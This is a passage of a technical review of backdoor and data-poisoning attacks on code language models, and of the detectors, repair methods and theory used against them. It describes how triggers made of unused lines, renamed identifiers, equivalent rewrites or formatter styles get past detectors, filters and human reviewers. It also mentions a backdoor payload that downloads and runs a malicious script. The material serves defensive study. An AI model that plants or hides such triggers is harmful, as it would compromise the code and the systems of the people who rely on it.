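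Vulnerability detectors also rely heavily on features unrelated to the flaw. In *Are We Learning the Right Features?*, Das, Fabiha and colleagues (2025) edited vulnerable functions to remove the features that made them vulnerable. Five detectors still classified the edited functions as vulnerable about 84% of the time. *Evaluating Line-level Localization Ability of Learning-based Code Vulnerability Detection Models* (2025) describes a CodeBERT model, trained on Devign, that correctly labelled a function vulnerable but based its prediction mostly on line 8, although the flaw was on line 4. Deleting a harmless line like line 8 could easily change the prediction.

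Adding a harmless line can have the same effect. *Learning-based Models for Vulnerability Detection* (2024) tested insignificant edits such as inserting `if(0) {}`, which does nothing, and found that every model it studied was unstable. Models that process code as a sequence of tokens, such as CodeBERT, were more stable than models that process it as a graph.

The natural backdoors that Chen and colleagues found can have the same effect. In an unpoisoned CodeBERT model, one chosen name changed the prediction for 57% of functions from "vulnerable" to "safe". Such names can be ordinary. In code search, changing `path` to `filename` moved a snippet with a hard-coded password-like key from sixth place to second, and `filename` appears in almost 4% of the Python examples in that dataset.

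For clone detection, a likely cause of the false alarms is that two clones stop looking alike when one of them loses an important line.

### A test that suits the method

The near-perfect recall is due in large part to how Hussain and colleagues chose the triggered inputs. They kept only inputs that the model labelled "vulnerable" (or "clone") without the trigger and the opposite with it. Removing the trigger line restores the clean input, so the answer always flips. OSeqL can therefore miss the trigger only if the outlier test fails to pick it out.

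The selection leaves out triggered functions that the model would have classified as safe anyway. This is reasonable for measuring harm, since the trigger didn't help the attacker in those cases, but finding the trigger would still reveal the attack. These cases are common with CodeBERT, which misses many vulnerable functions even without a trigger.

All the triggers were also single lines of unused code. Repeating the line would probably defeat OSeqL, just as it would CodePurify.

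### One correct flag in 270

If a share $\pi$ of inputs contains a trigger, the share of flags that are correct is

$$\frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f},$$

where $r$ is recall and $f$ is the false-alarm rate. For CodeBERT on defect detection, with braces ignored, $r$ is 99.8% and $f$ is about 27%.

Suppose that one input in 1,000 is triggered. Among 100,000 inputs, OSeqL flags nearly all of the 100 triggered ones and about 27,000 clean ones, so about one flag in 270 is correct. A reviewer who spent a minute on each flag would need about 450 hours, and might well stop looking carefully after so many false alarms.

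For half the flags to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.1%. The test used 448 clean inputs, too few to establish a rate that low. Even if OSeqL had raised no false alarms, its true rate could plausibly have been as high as 0.67%.

A flag is more likely to be correct if a team screens only code from unknown contributors. If one in 20 of those inputs contained a trigger, about one flag in six would be correct. The team might tolerate that many false alarms if it had few submissions to check.

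### Acting on the flags automatically

Mu and colleagues included OSeqL in their CodePurify comparison as an automatic defence, with no person checking the flagged line. They don't say what happened after OSeqL flagged a line, but the natural procedure is to delete it and use the model's new answer. The ASR columns below show averages over six settings with unused code and two with a renamed identifier.

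| Task | Model | Clean accuracy, no defence | Clean accuracy, OSeqL | ASR, unused code | ASR, renamed identifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defect detection | CodeBERT | 62.5% | 58.0% | 53% | 95% |
| Defect detection | CodeT5 | 60.5% | 52.3% | 69% | 92% |
| Clone detection | CodeBERT | 96.9% | 94.8% | 44% | 98% |
| Clone detection | CodeT5 | 97.3% | 94.5% | 43% | 99% |

OSeqL flags a line only if removing it changes the model's answer. Defect detection has two labels, so deleting a flagged line always reverses the answer, and a false alarm turns a correct answer into a wrong one. CodeT5's accuracy on this task fell from 60.54% to 52.27%, below the 54% that a program would score by always answering "safe". If false alarms were equally likely on right and wrong answers, this drop would mean that about 39% of CodeT5's answers were reversed.

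OSeqL did almost nothing against renamed identifiers, probably because, like ONION, it leaves the name's other occurrences in place.

For unused-code triggers, CodeBERT's ASR of 53% is about what Lee and colleagues found for an unpoisoned model, so the backdoor may have had little effect left. Yet if deletion always reverses the model's answer, OSeqL flagged only about 47% of the triggered functions. This figure differs from 99.8% largely because Mu and colleagues used every vulnerable function in the test set. In clone detection, an unpoisoned model makes few mistakes, so an ASR above 40% means that OSeqL missed many triggers. Some of these may have been several lines long, so that removing one line would leave most of the trigger in place.

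The two sets of clone-detection results are hard to reconcile. Reversing CodeBERT's answer on 87% of clean pairs would have lowered its accuracy to roughly 15%. An accuracy of 94.8% is possible only if at most about 8% of answers were reversed. The share of pairs that are clones may explain much of the difference, because removing a line can make two clones look different but seldom makes two unrelated functions look alike. Only 13% of the pairs that Mu and colleagues tested are clones. Hussain and colleagues don't give the share for their clean pairs.

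### Detectors for models that write code

OSeqL can't screen inputs to a model that writes code, because the output has no opposite label. *ConfGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) instead monitors the model's confidence as it generates text. A backdoored model was trained on the attacker's text many times, so once it begins to reproduce that text, it gives each token a probability close to 1. In normal output, its confidence drops where several continuations are plausible.

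ConfGuard stops the output and reports a backdoor when the model generates more than ten consecutive tokens, each with a probability above 0.99. It needs no second model and increased the average response time only from 5.42 to 5.44 seconds.

Wang and colleagues tested three models of seven or eight billion parameters on common-sense questions and chat. The attacker poisoned 10% of the training data to make the models output a command that downloads and runs a malicious script. Recall was 93% to 100%. False-alarm rates ranged from under 0.1% to 28%, and were about 4% to 6% on most of the chat tests. As with OSeqL, the choice of test inputs helps the detector, because they counted an input as triggered only if the output contained the whole malicious command.

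ConfGuard was not tested on programming tasks, where long runs of near-certain tokens are normal. A program-repair model copies most of its input, so ConfGuard would probably stop many correct repairs. It would also miss a malicious change too short to produce a run of more than ten tokens, such as one wrong operator.

Yan, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning*, found that BAIT, a scanner for general language models, can flag harmless code models and miss poisoned ones. BAIT adds a possible first token of the attacker's text to many clean prompts and checks whether the model always continues in the same way. Harmless models often do this when writing ordinary code. After `month`, for example, a model may keep listing the names of the months. BAIT can also miss real attacks, because a poisoned model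 may write the same vulnerability with different variable names. Even when Yan and colleagues supplied the correct first token, BAIT recovered the attacker's code in only 43% of 84 poisoned models.

The scanner CodeScan compares the structure of the generated code after removing superficial differences. A language model then checks whether any recurring structure is vulnerable. CodeScan correctly classified more than 97% of 117 models as poisoned or clean. It examines the whole model before use, so it does not flag individual requests. The defender has to choose which vulnerabilities to look for and supply suitable prompts, so CodeScan can miss an attack based on any other vulnerability.

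### What should follow a flag

Refusing every flagged input would block more than a quarter of legitimate requests to CodeBERT, even with braces ignored. Human review is more practical because OSeqL points to a particular line. In the CodeBERT defect-detection test, OSeqL identified the right line in all 441 triggered inputs that it flagged. A reviewer can quickly see that nothing uses `capacity`.

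A compiler can do much of this check by warning about unused variables and code that never runs, which would leave fewer flags for a person to review. But Hussain and colleagues note that earlier attacks hid triggers from analysis tools by wrapping them in mathematical expressions. The check also misses renamed variables, since the program uses them. A reviewer could skip functions that the model already calls vulnerable, because the attacker wants the model to answer "safe".

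A second model can be used to check a flagged input, but it should be trained on different data. Models trained on the same poisoned dataset may learn the same backdoor, and Chen and colleagues found that even natural triggers transfer between models trained on the same data. If the second model is also right only 62% of the time, its disagreement with the first is weak evidence. Asking it whether the flagged line affects the program's result may be more useful than asking whether the function is vulnerable.

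A defender can learn more from flags by pooling them. *MT4DP* (2025), a detector for code search, groups queries that contain the same word and ranks the words by how many of the queries containing them it has flagged. In one example, it identified "file" as the word the attacker had targeted. It then looked for code that recurred in the results of those queries, and an inserted logging statement ranked first. Renamed identifiers were harder to find this way because ordinary names also recur often.

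Once someone has confirmed a trigger, the system can check inputs for it directly. *From Poisoned to Aware* (2025) gives a language model a list of suspected triggers and has it look for exact or similar matches in each new request. This avoids repeating the search for triggers, but it works only for those on the list.

OSeqL's running time also affects where it can be used. Hussain and colleagues measured about 3.5 seconds per input for defect detection and 6 seconds for clone detection. Mu and colleagues measured 0.45 and 1.07 seconds, and the difference may be due to hardware or settings. A few seconds hardly matter when a developer checks one function before merging it, but scanning 100,000 functions at 3.5 seconds each would take about four days on one machine.

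Defenders can also use a confirmed attack to find the poisoned data. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) presents CodeTracer, a tool that does this for code-completion models. After a user reports a malicious completion, a language model describes its unsafe behaviour. CodeTracer then retrieves the 500 training files with the most similar code, and the language model judges whether each one behaves in the same unsafe way.

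In the main tests, most attacks used 20 poisoned files among 80,000 clean ones. CodeTracer missed at most 3% of the poisoned files. In one test it also flagged 40 clean files, a negligible loss for training. After the flagged files were removed, the attack success rate was 3% or lower. Each investigation took less than 50 seconds and cost about $0.33.

CodeTracer depends on a correct report, and Gao and colleagues assume that users report honestly. An attacker could submit a fabricated completion to make the developer delete good training data, so the researchers recommend that a person briefly review each report. The method also needs malicious code to search for, so it can't start from a defect detector that only answers "safe".

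## What happens when the trigger looks like ordinary code?

Detection becomes much less reliable. Detectors tested on such triggers usually find fewer than a third of the poisoned examples, and some flag clean code more often than poisoned code. Repairing the model can still work, but the best results depend on finding the trigger first, and the available search methods find only triggers that are names.

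Most detectors for code work only if the trigger stands out. KillBadCode, for example, relies on the observation in *Show Me Your Code! Kill Code Poisoning* that attackers typically choose rare tokens or code that never runs. This assumption fails when an attacker uses a legitimate but uncommon way of writing something as the trigger, or when a trigger arises by accident from clean data.

### Triggers made from equivalent rewrites

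Ye and colleagues studied triggers that rewrite code into an equivalent form, leaving no unused line for a compiler to report. They compared these triggers with three earlier attacks: one inserts unused code, another adds `_rb` to names, and the third, AFRAIDOOR, fits a misleading name to each program. The main tests covered defect detection, clone detection, code translation and program repair.

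Triggers that look like ordinary code can be less effective when little of the training data is poisoned. With 1% of the defect-detection data poisoned, the rewrites had an attack success rate of 70% on CodeBERT, compared with 88% or more for the other attacks. With 5% poisoned, the rewrites reached at least 93% on all four tasks.

The next table shows how four detectors performed on two other models, with 10% of the data poisoned. BadActs and DAN compare the model's internal activity on an example with its normal activity on clean examples. "Other triggers" gives the lowest and highest recall for the three earlier attacks.

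| Detector | Model | Recall, rewrites | False-alarm rate, rewrites | Recall, other triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation clustering | CodeT5 | 16% | 23% | 40% to 99% |
| Spectral signatures | CodeT5 | 19% | 4% | 44% to 82% |
| BadActs | CodeT5 | 17% | 4% | 34% to 67% |
| DAN | CodeT5 | 21% | 4% | 58% to 73% |
| Activation clustering | StarCoder | 48% | 26% | 77% to 100% |
| Spectral signatures | StarCoder | 30% | 3% | 23% to 44% |
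| BadActs | StarCoder | 2% | 5% | 45% to 62% |
| DAN | StarCoder | 3% | 5% | 45% to 62% |

In three of the eight rows, the detector flagged a larger share of clean examples than of poisoned ones, so deleting what it flagged would raise the poisoned share. Even at the highest recall, 48%, deleting the flagged examples would remove a quarter of the clean ones and leave about 7% of the remaining data poisoned. That 7% is more than the 5% that was enough for a strong backdoor in CodeBERT.

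Ye and colleagues did not include KillBadCode in this comparison. They argue that it would miss most rewrites because each one consists of tokens that normally appear next to each other. But they say the same about unused code, and KillBadCode found every poisoned example of that kind in its main tests, so their argument needs to be tested experimentally. *Transferable Backdoor Attacks for Code Models via Sharpness-Aware Adversarial Perturbation* provides some indirect support, reporting that KillBadCode had 100% recall on fixed and grammar-generated triggers in most datasets but did worse on triggers that adapt to the surrounding code.

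People also struggled to spot the rewrites. Ye and colleagues asked two groups of ten people with computer science backgrounds to pick out poisoned examples by majority vote. The groups found 92% and 100% of the examples with unused code, but only 42% and 50% of the rewrites. More than half of the examples they flagged while looking for rewrites were clean.

### Imposing one style on all the code

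If the trigger is a coding style, a defender can try to remove it by converting all the code to another style. Ye and colleagues tested this on defect detection with CodeBERT, using an unusual layout of the `for` loop as the trigger. They sorted 25 coding patterns into nine types, such as loop layouts or ways of adding one to a variable. Swapping one pattern for another of the same type doesn't change what the program does.

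| Pattern imposed on all code | ASR, 1% poisoned | ASR, 5% | ASR, 10% | Clean accuracy, 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 89.1% | 93.7% | 62.1% |
| Same type, different pattern | 5.2% | 7.2% | 9.0% | 63.5% |
| Different type | 86.2% | 89.0% | 93.6% | 62.0% |
| The trigger pattern itself | 96.6% | 99.2% | 100.0% | 61.8% |

Imposing a different pattern of the same type removed nearly all of the backdoor without reducing accuracy, but imposing a pattern of another type made no difference. The defender therefore has to know which type of pattern the attacker chose, but not the exact pattern. (The 7.2% presumably leaves out ordinary errors, because triggers that hardly worked still scored 25% to 30% elsewhere in the paper.)

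The last row is hard to explain, because if every clean example contained the trigger pattern, the pattern would no longer predict the attacker's label. In another of the paper's experiments, the ASR did fall below 50% when 60% of the clean data contained the pattern.

A defender who doesn't know the trigger's type could convert all nine types to their most common forms. This should avoid adding the trigger by mistake, because an attacker needs a rare pattern. But it would cover only those nine types, which Ye and colleagues describe as a small part of what an attacker could use. Converting all nine might also reduce accuracy more than converting one.

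Removing only one pattern from a two-pattern trigger can leave the backdoor almost as effective. In one model, the trigger combined a loop layout with a way of incrementing a variable, and the average attack success rate was 83%. Removing the loop layout lowered the rate to 32%, but removing the increment pattern lowered it only to 81%, because the model had learned to respond mainly to the loop.

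A language model can rewrite code in a standard style without a list of types. Ye and colleagues gave ten models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3, 100 poisoned examples of each attack. On average, the models disrupted 97% of the earlier triggers but only 63% of the rewrite triggers, with a range of 48% to 77% for the latter and no clear relation to model size. All ten models date from 2024 or early 2025, so newer ones may do better.

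If 5% of the training data is poisoned, disrupting 63% of the triggers still leaves working triggers in nearly 2% of the data. The examples with disrupted triggers still have the wrong output, which adds noise. Rewriting is also slow. According to *DeCoMa* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a language model takes 36 seconds to rewrite a sample of about 500 tokens. At that speed, rewriting Devign's 21,854 training functions one at a time would take about nine days.

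### Looking for a style that predicts the output

Ye and colleagues propose measuring how common each style is in a training corpus, so that defenders can look for unusual deviations. They also suggest tracking who submitted the code, developing lightweight rule-based normalisers, and training models to give the same answer to equivalent versions of a program. The last two are forms of prevention. Ye and colleagues tested none of these proposals beyond the style conversion already described.

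A rare style is weak evidence of poisoning by itself, because ordinary code contains many rare styles. It is more suspicious if it keeps appearing with the same output. Xiao and colleagues designed DeCoMa to search for such pairs in order to remove watermarks, which dataset owners plant to show that somebody has trained on their data. These watermarks work like backdoors, and some consist of equivalent rewrites of code.

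DeCoMa works in four steps.

1. It replaces names, numbers, strings and smaller expressions with placeholders, so that many versions of a rewrite count as one pattern. It also records the words inside names and comments.
2. It counts how often each input pattern occurs together with each output pattern.
3. It selects pairs whose count is more than three standard deviations above the mean, both among pairs with the same input pattern and among pairs with the same output pattern.
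4. It discards pairs that are also unusually frequent in code known to be clean, such as `numpy` with `np`, and deletes every example that contains one of the remaining pairs.

A trigger that looks like ordinary code can still be detected, provided that the detector looks at the link between input and output across the whole dataset. One such detector had 100% recall in all 14 scenarios tested, which covered code completion, summarisation and search, and it processed 450,000 examples in 17 minutes. Activation clustering, spectral signatures and CodeDetector all failed in an example with a rewrite-based watermark.

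This test can't work as it stands for defect detection, which has only two possible outputs. With two counts, the larger is always 0.71 standard deviations above their mean, however lopsided they are. A count can be more than three standard deviations above the mean only if there are at least 11 possible outputs. A defender could instead compare patterns by the share of each one's occurrences that are labeled "safe". A similar comparison helps explain where natural backdoors come from.

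### Backdoors that nobody planted

*Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) described natural counterparts of many planted backdoors in image and text models. Chen and colleagues looked for natural backdoors in code models by applying EliBadCode's trigger inversion to 44 combinations of model, task and target output.

Natural backdoors are usually weaker than planted ones. In defect detection, the average ASR over the two possible target labels ranged from 6% for CodeT5 to 68% for UniXcoder. In tasks where the model writes text or code, it was mostly below 10%. Two models with more than a billion parameters, StarCoder and DeepSeek-Coder, averaged 5% and 7% on code summarisation.

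Natural triggers also leave less for a detector to find inside the model. In CodeBERT's last layer, a planted trigger moved a function's representation by an average distance of 7.8, compared with 2.8 for a natural trigger. Functions with the planted trigger formed clusters separate from clean functions, and activation clustering and spectral signatures both rely on that separation. Functions with the natural trigger stayed mixed with clean ones.

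Chen and colleagues tested whether skewed data could be the cause. For each token $t$ in the training code, they calculated $x_t$, the share of its occurrences that come with the target output. They then compared it with the average for all tokens:

$$z_t = \frac{x_t - \mu}{\sigma},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of those shares. They called a token biased if $z_t$ was above 3. In code search and summarisation, every trigger they examined contained at least one biased token. For searches that include the word "file", the trigger contained `filename`, with a score of 6.5.

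The researchers then removed one token at a time from the triggers. In code search, the full trigger moved snippets to an average of 31% of the way down the results, compared with 41% when `filename` was removed. Assuming the snippets would rank near the middle without a trigger, removing that one token roughly halved the trigger's effect. Removing an unbiased token generally changed little.

The five most biased tokens worked only slightly better than five random ones, so biased tokens weren't enough by themselves. They apparently have to be combined with the right other tokens. Chen and colleagues also varied seven training settings, including the learning rate and the number of epochs, but the attack success rate for defect detection stayed around 40%.

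Skewed data is therefore a well-supported cause of natural backdoors in search and summarisation. The reported token-bias results don't cover defect detection, where the natural backdoors were strongest. Some of the bias is legitimate, because code that uses the name `filename` often deals with files. Chen and colleagues accept this and argue that the problem is a model's excessive reliance on such a token, but they acknowledge that the line between legitimate and excessive reliance is not always clear.

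### Filtering fails and repair works

These are the results of five defences against natural backdoors in defect detection. Each cell gives the ASR, followed by clean accuracy in brackets.

| Defence | CodeBERT | CodeT5 | UniXcoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7% (61.3%) | 6.4% (60.4%) | 68.1% (65.6%) |
| Activation clustering | 23.6% (60.9%) | 11.9% (62.0%) | 28.7% (61.7%) |
| KillBadCode | 43.6% (64.6%) | 4.3% (65.5%) | 62.5% (64.9%) |
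| DeCE | 47.1% (63.7%) | 11.6% (67.3%) | 68.4% (65.4%) |
| CodePurify | 15.4% (61.1%) | 4.6% (58.6%) | 29.1% (63.2%) |
| Unlearning | 1.9% (62.6%) | 5.7% (59.6%) | 1.2% (65.6%) |

Repairing the finished model worked better than filtering the training data, which reverses the usual ranking. Repair nearly eliminated the two strong backdoors without lowering accuracy, while filtering, often recommended as the practical option, gave inconsistent protection at best. KillBadCode had no poisoned examples to find. DeCE slows learning from examples that look implausible to the model, but a natural trigger comes from ordinary examples with correct outputs.

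Activation clustering did lower the ASR for CodeBERT and UniXcoder, which is surprising because there were no poisoned samples to remove. One possible reason is that Chen and colleagues tested every defence with triggers they had found in the original models. Retraining on part of the data produces a different model, and natural triggers are generally less effective on models other than the one they were found in. A new search on the retrained models might have found more effective triggers.

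Small differences in the table are unreliable. KillBadCode and DeCE raised CodeT5's accuracy by five and seven points, though neither method has an obvious way to do that. The rise in CodeBERT's ASR from 37.7% to 43.6% after KillBadCode may therefore mean only that the filter had no effect.

Unlearning was less impressive where the backdoor was weak. In defect detection, it barely changed CodeT5's ASR, and KillBadCode and CodePurify both achieved lower ASRs. In program repair, it reduced CodeBERT's ASR from 5.9% to 2.7%, but activation clustering did the same, and two other defences came within 0.1 percentage points.

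Unlearning noticeably worsened performance in code summarisation and code search. In summarisation, it lowered METEOR, a score for how well a summary matches a reference, from 31.1 to 27.7 for CodeT5 and from 30.4 to 27.9 for UniXcoder. Code search was measured by mean reciprocal rank, which is 100 if the correct snippet always comes first and 50 if it always comes second. Unlearning lowered this score by 2.5 to 4.6 points, from about 82. It also moved triggered snippets from around 27% of the way down the results to between 47% and 50%, whereas the other defences left them between 31% and 38%. The position near the middle is good evidence that unlearning broke the link between the trigger and a high ranking and didn't reverse it, since a reversed link would have pushed the snippets well below the middle.

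### Repair reaches only the triggers that the search finds

This comparison favored unlearning because the same search method supplied both the triggers that unlearning removed and the triggers used to test it. Chen and colleagues warn that an attacker who finds a trigger the search missed could still exploit the repaired model, with close to the original attack success rate.

ScanNBT is designed to find more of the triggers than EliBadCode, which keeps improving one candidate and so tends to produce variations on the same name. After ten rounds without improvement, ScanNBT saves its best trigger, bans the tokens in it and starts again. In a search for names that make CodeBERT classify vulnerable functions as safe, 93% of the tokens in ScanNBT's triggers were distinct, compared with 21% for EliBadCode. ScanNBT's average attack success rate was also slightly higher, at 36% compared with 32%,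 and both searches took about 15 minutes.

Banning tokens that were already used guarantees some of that variety. No search of this kind can show that it has found every trigger. Chen and colleagues didn't repeat the unlearning experiment with the larger set, so it isn't known how much more protection ScanNBT provides.

Neither search can find a structural trigger, such as a loop layout. Both use gradients to guide token swaps in a name, and a program's structure can't change in such small steps without breaking its syntax. The repair method that worked on natural backdoors therefore can't start on most of the rewrites Ye and colleagues used.

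Attempts to repair a model without knowing the trigger have worked poorly against a related attack. *Poison with Style* (Tran, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) uses the layout produced by an automatic code formatter as the trigger, so developers can activate the backdoor by formatting their code as usual. The attacker trains and publishes the model and poisons half of the final training examples, which is harder to defend against than a small amount of poison in public data.

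Researchers tested two repairs on a seven-billion-parameter model, with five types of vulnerability. Before repair, 72% to 98% of the completions for triggered inputs were vulnerable. The range was 60% to 98% after further training on 8,000 secure scripts, and 58% to 93% after BEEAR, a repair method that assumes triggered inputs are clearly separate from other inputs inside the model. Without the trigger, 3% to 24% of the unrepaired model's completions were vulnerable, so ordinary errors explain only part of the rates for triggered inputs.

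A third defence, SVEN, adjusts the model's instructions to favour secure code. It lowered the ASR to about 20%, but mainly by breaking the output, as the share of code that compiled fell from 99% to 53%. Running every input through a different formatter would presumably remove the trigger, as converting loop layouts did for Ye and colleagues, but the defender would first have to suspect the formatting. Changing only parts of the style had a limited effect in Tran and colleagues' tests.

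## Is detection easier than prevention in principle?

Detection is not, in general, easier than prevention. Manoj and Blum prove in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (2021) that, under strong assumptions, finding the poisoned examples in training data and learning a classifier that resists the trigger are nearly equivalent problems. Theoretical results for other settings are mixed. A dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor that no efficient inspection of the model will reveal, but for some simple tasks a defender can remove such a backdoor without finding it.

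### Spare room for a trigger

Manoj and Blum study the usual poisoning attack on binary classifiers. The learner chooses the classifier that makes the fewest mistakes on the clean and poisoned data combined.

Whether this attack can work depends on what they call memorization capacity, the room that a class of models has to fit arbitrary labels on irrelevant inputs while staying correct on real ones. Let $h^*$ give the true labels, let $D$ be the distribution of real inputs, and let $X_1,\dots,X_k$ be sets of inputs that don't overlap. The class can memorize these sets if, for every choice of labels $b_1,\dots,b_k$, it contains a classifier $h$ with

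$$h(x)=b_i \;\text{ for all } x\in X_i, \qquad \Pr_{x\sim D}\big[h(x)=h^*(x)\big]=1.$$

The memorization capacity is the largest $k$ for which such sets exist.

Suppose a linear classifier with three features computes $w_1x_1+w_2x_2+w_3x_3$ and outputs "safe" if the total is positive and "vulnerable" if it is negative. If $x_3$ counts unused variables and no real function has any, then all the real data lie in the plane $x_3=0$, and the third weight never affects a real prediction.

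Suppose also that the first two terms always add up to something between −5 and 5. The attacker's trigger is one unused variable, which makes $x_3=1$. If $w_3$ is 10, every triggered function has a total between 5 and 15, so the answer is always "safe". If $w_3$ is −10, the answer is always "vulnerable". Clean accuracy is identical in both cases, so the memorization capacity is at least one. A few poisoned examples labelled "safe" are enough to push $w_3$ toward 10 rather than −10 during training.

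If the data for a linear classifier occupy $s$ dimensions of a $d$-dimensional space, the capacity is at least $d-s$. An attacker can use each spare dimension for a separate backdoor. If there are enough spare dimensions, a random direction will probably work as a trigger, so the attacker doesn't need to know what the real data look like.

Manoj and Blum prove that a successful attack exists if the capacity is at least one and that none exists if it is zero, where the capacity counts only sets that the allowed triggers can produce. The number of poisoned examples that suffices for an attack depends on the complexity of the model class and doesn't grow with the amount of clean data. This agrees with Souly and colleagues' finding that attacks on language models need a nearly constant number of poisoned examples.

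A capacity of zero does not rule out backdoors that add some clean error, because the theorem counts an attack as successful only if clean error can be made as small as one likes. A model that already misclassifies 38% of functions might fit the trigger while making a few more mistakes.

### When removing the spare direction is free

In the three-feature example, a defender can set $x_3$ to zero for every input. This form of prevention disables the trigger completely, changes no clean prediction, and requires no detector. The equivalent for source code is to delete unused variables before passing a function to the model.

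Setting $x_3$ to zero can reduce accuracy if the third feature carries information. Suppose that in 4% of real functions a programmer computed a buffer's length, stored it in a variable and forgot to check it. The unused variable is then a symptom of the flaw, and removing that information may change correct answers of "vulnerable" to "safe".

These functions also make the attack harder, because clean examples push $w_3$ down while poisoned ones push it up. Manoj and Blum show that the capacity of linear classifiers falls to zero when the real data fill a solid convex region with no unused directions. But a more flexible model could learn to treat `capacity = 5333` differently from all other unused variables, so it would again have capacity for the trigger. A defender who doesn't know the trigger would then still have to delete useful evidence to be sure of removing it.

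The defender must also know which direction is spare. Searching for features that are always zero can reveal it only in clean data, because the poisoned training set contains examples with $x_3=1$.

### Robust training either resists the trigger or exposes it

A defender who knows what kinds of trigger to expect can train the model to answer correctly whichever of them an input contains. This is robust training, and it minimizes

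$$L_{\text{rob}}(h)=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{(x,y)\in S}\;\max_{p\in F}\;\mathbf{1}\big[h(p(x))\neq y\big],$$

where $S$ is the training set and $F$ is the family of changes that the attacker might make, including no change at all. An example counts as a mistake if any change in the family leads to the wrong answer.

Poisoned examples conflict with this goal. If $F$ includes adding `int capacity = 5333;`, robust training requires the classifier to label a clean vulnerable function "vulnerable" both with and without that line. A poisoned example labels a vulnerable function containing the line "safe". If there are few poisoned examples, the classifier with the lowest loss ignores them and so resists the trigger. If there are many, the loss stays high for any classifier, which is a warning that something is wrong with the data.

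Manoj and Blum prove a theorem to this effect. With enough data, a learner who can minimize the robust loss will, with high probability, either obtain a classifier that resists the backdoor or correctly reject the training set as corrupted. They assume that the learner knows $F$, that no change in $F$ alters a true label, that some classifier in the class labels every real input correctly, and that the robust loss is simple enough to generalize from a finite sample. A rejection doesn't identify the poisoned examples.

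They also tried robust training on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with a small "X" in the corner as the trigger and 0 as the target label.

| Share poisoned | ASR, ordinary training | ASR, robust training | Clean error, ordinary | Clean error, robust | Robust loss on training data, after robust training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 1% | 2% | 9% |
| 5% | 100% | 0% | 1% | 3% | 13% |
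| 15% | 100% | 1% | 1% | 3% | 24% |
| 20% | 100% | 0% | 2% | 3% | 27% |
| 30% | 100% | 5% | 1% | 6% | 41% |

Robust training stopped nearly all the attacks and added one or two points of clean error at poisoning rates up to 20%. At 5% poisoning, the loss was 13% instead of 9%, which is a weak warning that someone who had never trained on the clean digits might miss, but the backdoor didn't work in that case. The test favoured the defence in one respect, because the "X" stayed within the limit on pixel changes that the defence assumed.

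### Filtering and resistant learning are nearly equivalent

Two further theorems connect finding poisoned examples with learning a resistant classifier. In one direction, robust training on a filtered dataset produces a resistant classifier if at most a third of the original data is poisoned, the filter keeps almost all the clean examples, and some classifier can fit the filtered data with low robust loss.

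The other direction is more surprising, because it turns a method for learning resistant classifiers into a filter:

1. The defender splits the training data randomly into two halves.
2. The learning method produces one resistant classifier from each half.
3. Each classifier labels the half that it was not trained on.
4. The defender deletes every example whose recorded label differs from the classifier's answer.

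A resistant classifier gives a poisoned example its true label, which contradicts the attacker's label, so the procedure deletes nearly all the poisoned examples. It keeps nearly all the clean ones because the classifier labels them correctly. The proof covers poisoning rates up to one sixth and needs a learning method that tolerates twice the actual rate, which is one reason the two problems are only nearly equivalent. The equivalence concerns the amount of data required, and extends to computing time only if the learner can minimize the robust loss efficiently.

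The second procedure depends heavily on the classifier being almost always right. On clone detection, a resistant classifier as good as an unpoisoned CodeBERT would misclassify about 3% of clean pairs, so the procedure would delete those along with about 92% of the poisoned pairs, since the floor that Lee and colleagues measured is about 8%. On defect detection, it would delete about 38% of clean functions and only 37% to 49% of poisoned ones, which is hardly better than deleting at random. An excellent preventive method would therefore not provide a useful filter for a task that the model can barely do.

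The theorems also require more of a filter than most practical work does. Their filter must prepare the data for robust training, and the final classifier must resist every trigger in $F$. KillBadCode only has to remove one attacker's examples so that ordinary training is safe. That could be an easier problem, and the equivalence does not rule it out.

The theorems concern only training data, so they also don't compare defences that act while the model is in use, such as OSeqL and CodePurify. They don't cover deep networks either. Manoj and Blum acknowledge that the standard arguments they use can't explain why neural networks generalize, and that minimizing the robust loss may be intractable. Minimizing it for code would require the learner to search through possible insertions, new names and rewrites for the worst version of each training function, and to repeat the search as the model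 changed.

### Why every detector needs an assumption

According to *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023), a learner who knows the trigger family has a large advantage, but every defence needs some assumption of this kind. The paper considers the same situation, in which an attacker poisons part of the data and the defender trains the model.

Khaddaj and colleagues pasted hats onto some of the cat pictures in ImageNet and left the labels alone. Adding a hat to a picture of something else then pushed the model towards answering "cat". In unaltered ImageNet, a tennis ball has a similar effect because of the kinds of pictures in the "tennis ball" class. Nobody can tell from the data alone whether an attacker or an accident created such a link. Khaddaj and colleagues support this claim with examples rather than a general proof, but the natural backdoors in code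 models fit it well. The same difficulty affects prevention, since suppressing a feature also requires choosing which one to suppress.

Their own assumption is that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. Let $g(k)$ be the model's average output on examples that contain a feature, after training on $k$ other examples that contain it. The strength of the feature is

$$s(k)=g(k+1)-g(k),$$

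the effect of one more training example. If some other feature were stronger than the trigger, they argue, it would make a better backdoor, and a detector would have no reason to prefer the weaker one.

Under this assumption, Khaddaj and colleagues prove that the poisoned examples are the unique solution to an optimization problem if a linear formula predicts each training example's effect on the model accurately enough. Solving the problem exactly is impractical, so they used an approximate search. To estimate the effects, they trained 100,000 models on random subsets of CIFAR-10.

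In eight attacks, removing the 10% or 20% of examples with the highest scores and retraining raised accuracy on triggered pictures from 11–76% to 83–85% and lowered clean accuracy by 1.6 to 3.3 points. The retrained models therefore usually classified triggered pictures correctly, which a low attack success rate alone would not show.

The assumption at first failed for one attack that poisoned 5% of the data. The models had learned the trigger so thoroughly that another poisoned example made no difference, so the trigger's measured strength was about zero. Training on smaller random subsets fixed the problem, but a defender would have to notice that the original subsets were too large, and few could afford to train so many models.

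### Detecting altered inputs can be as hard as classifying them

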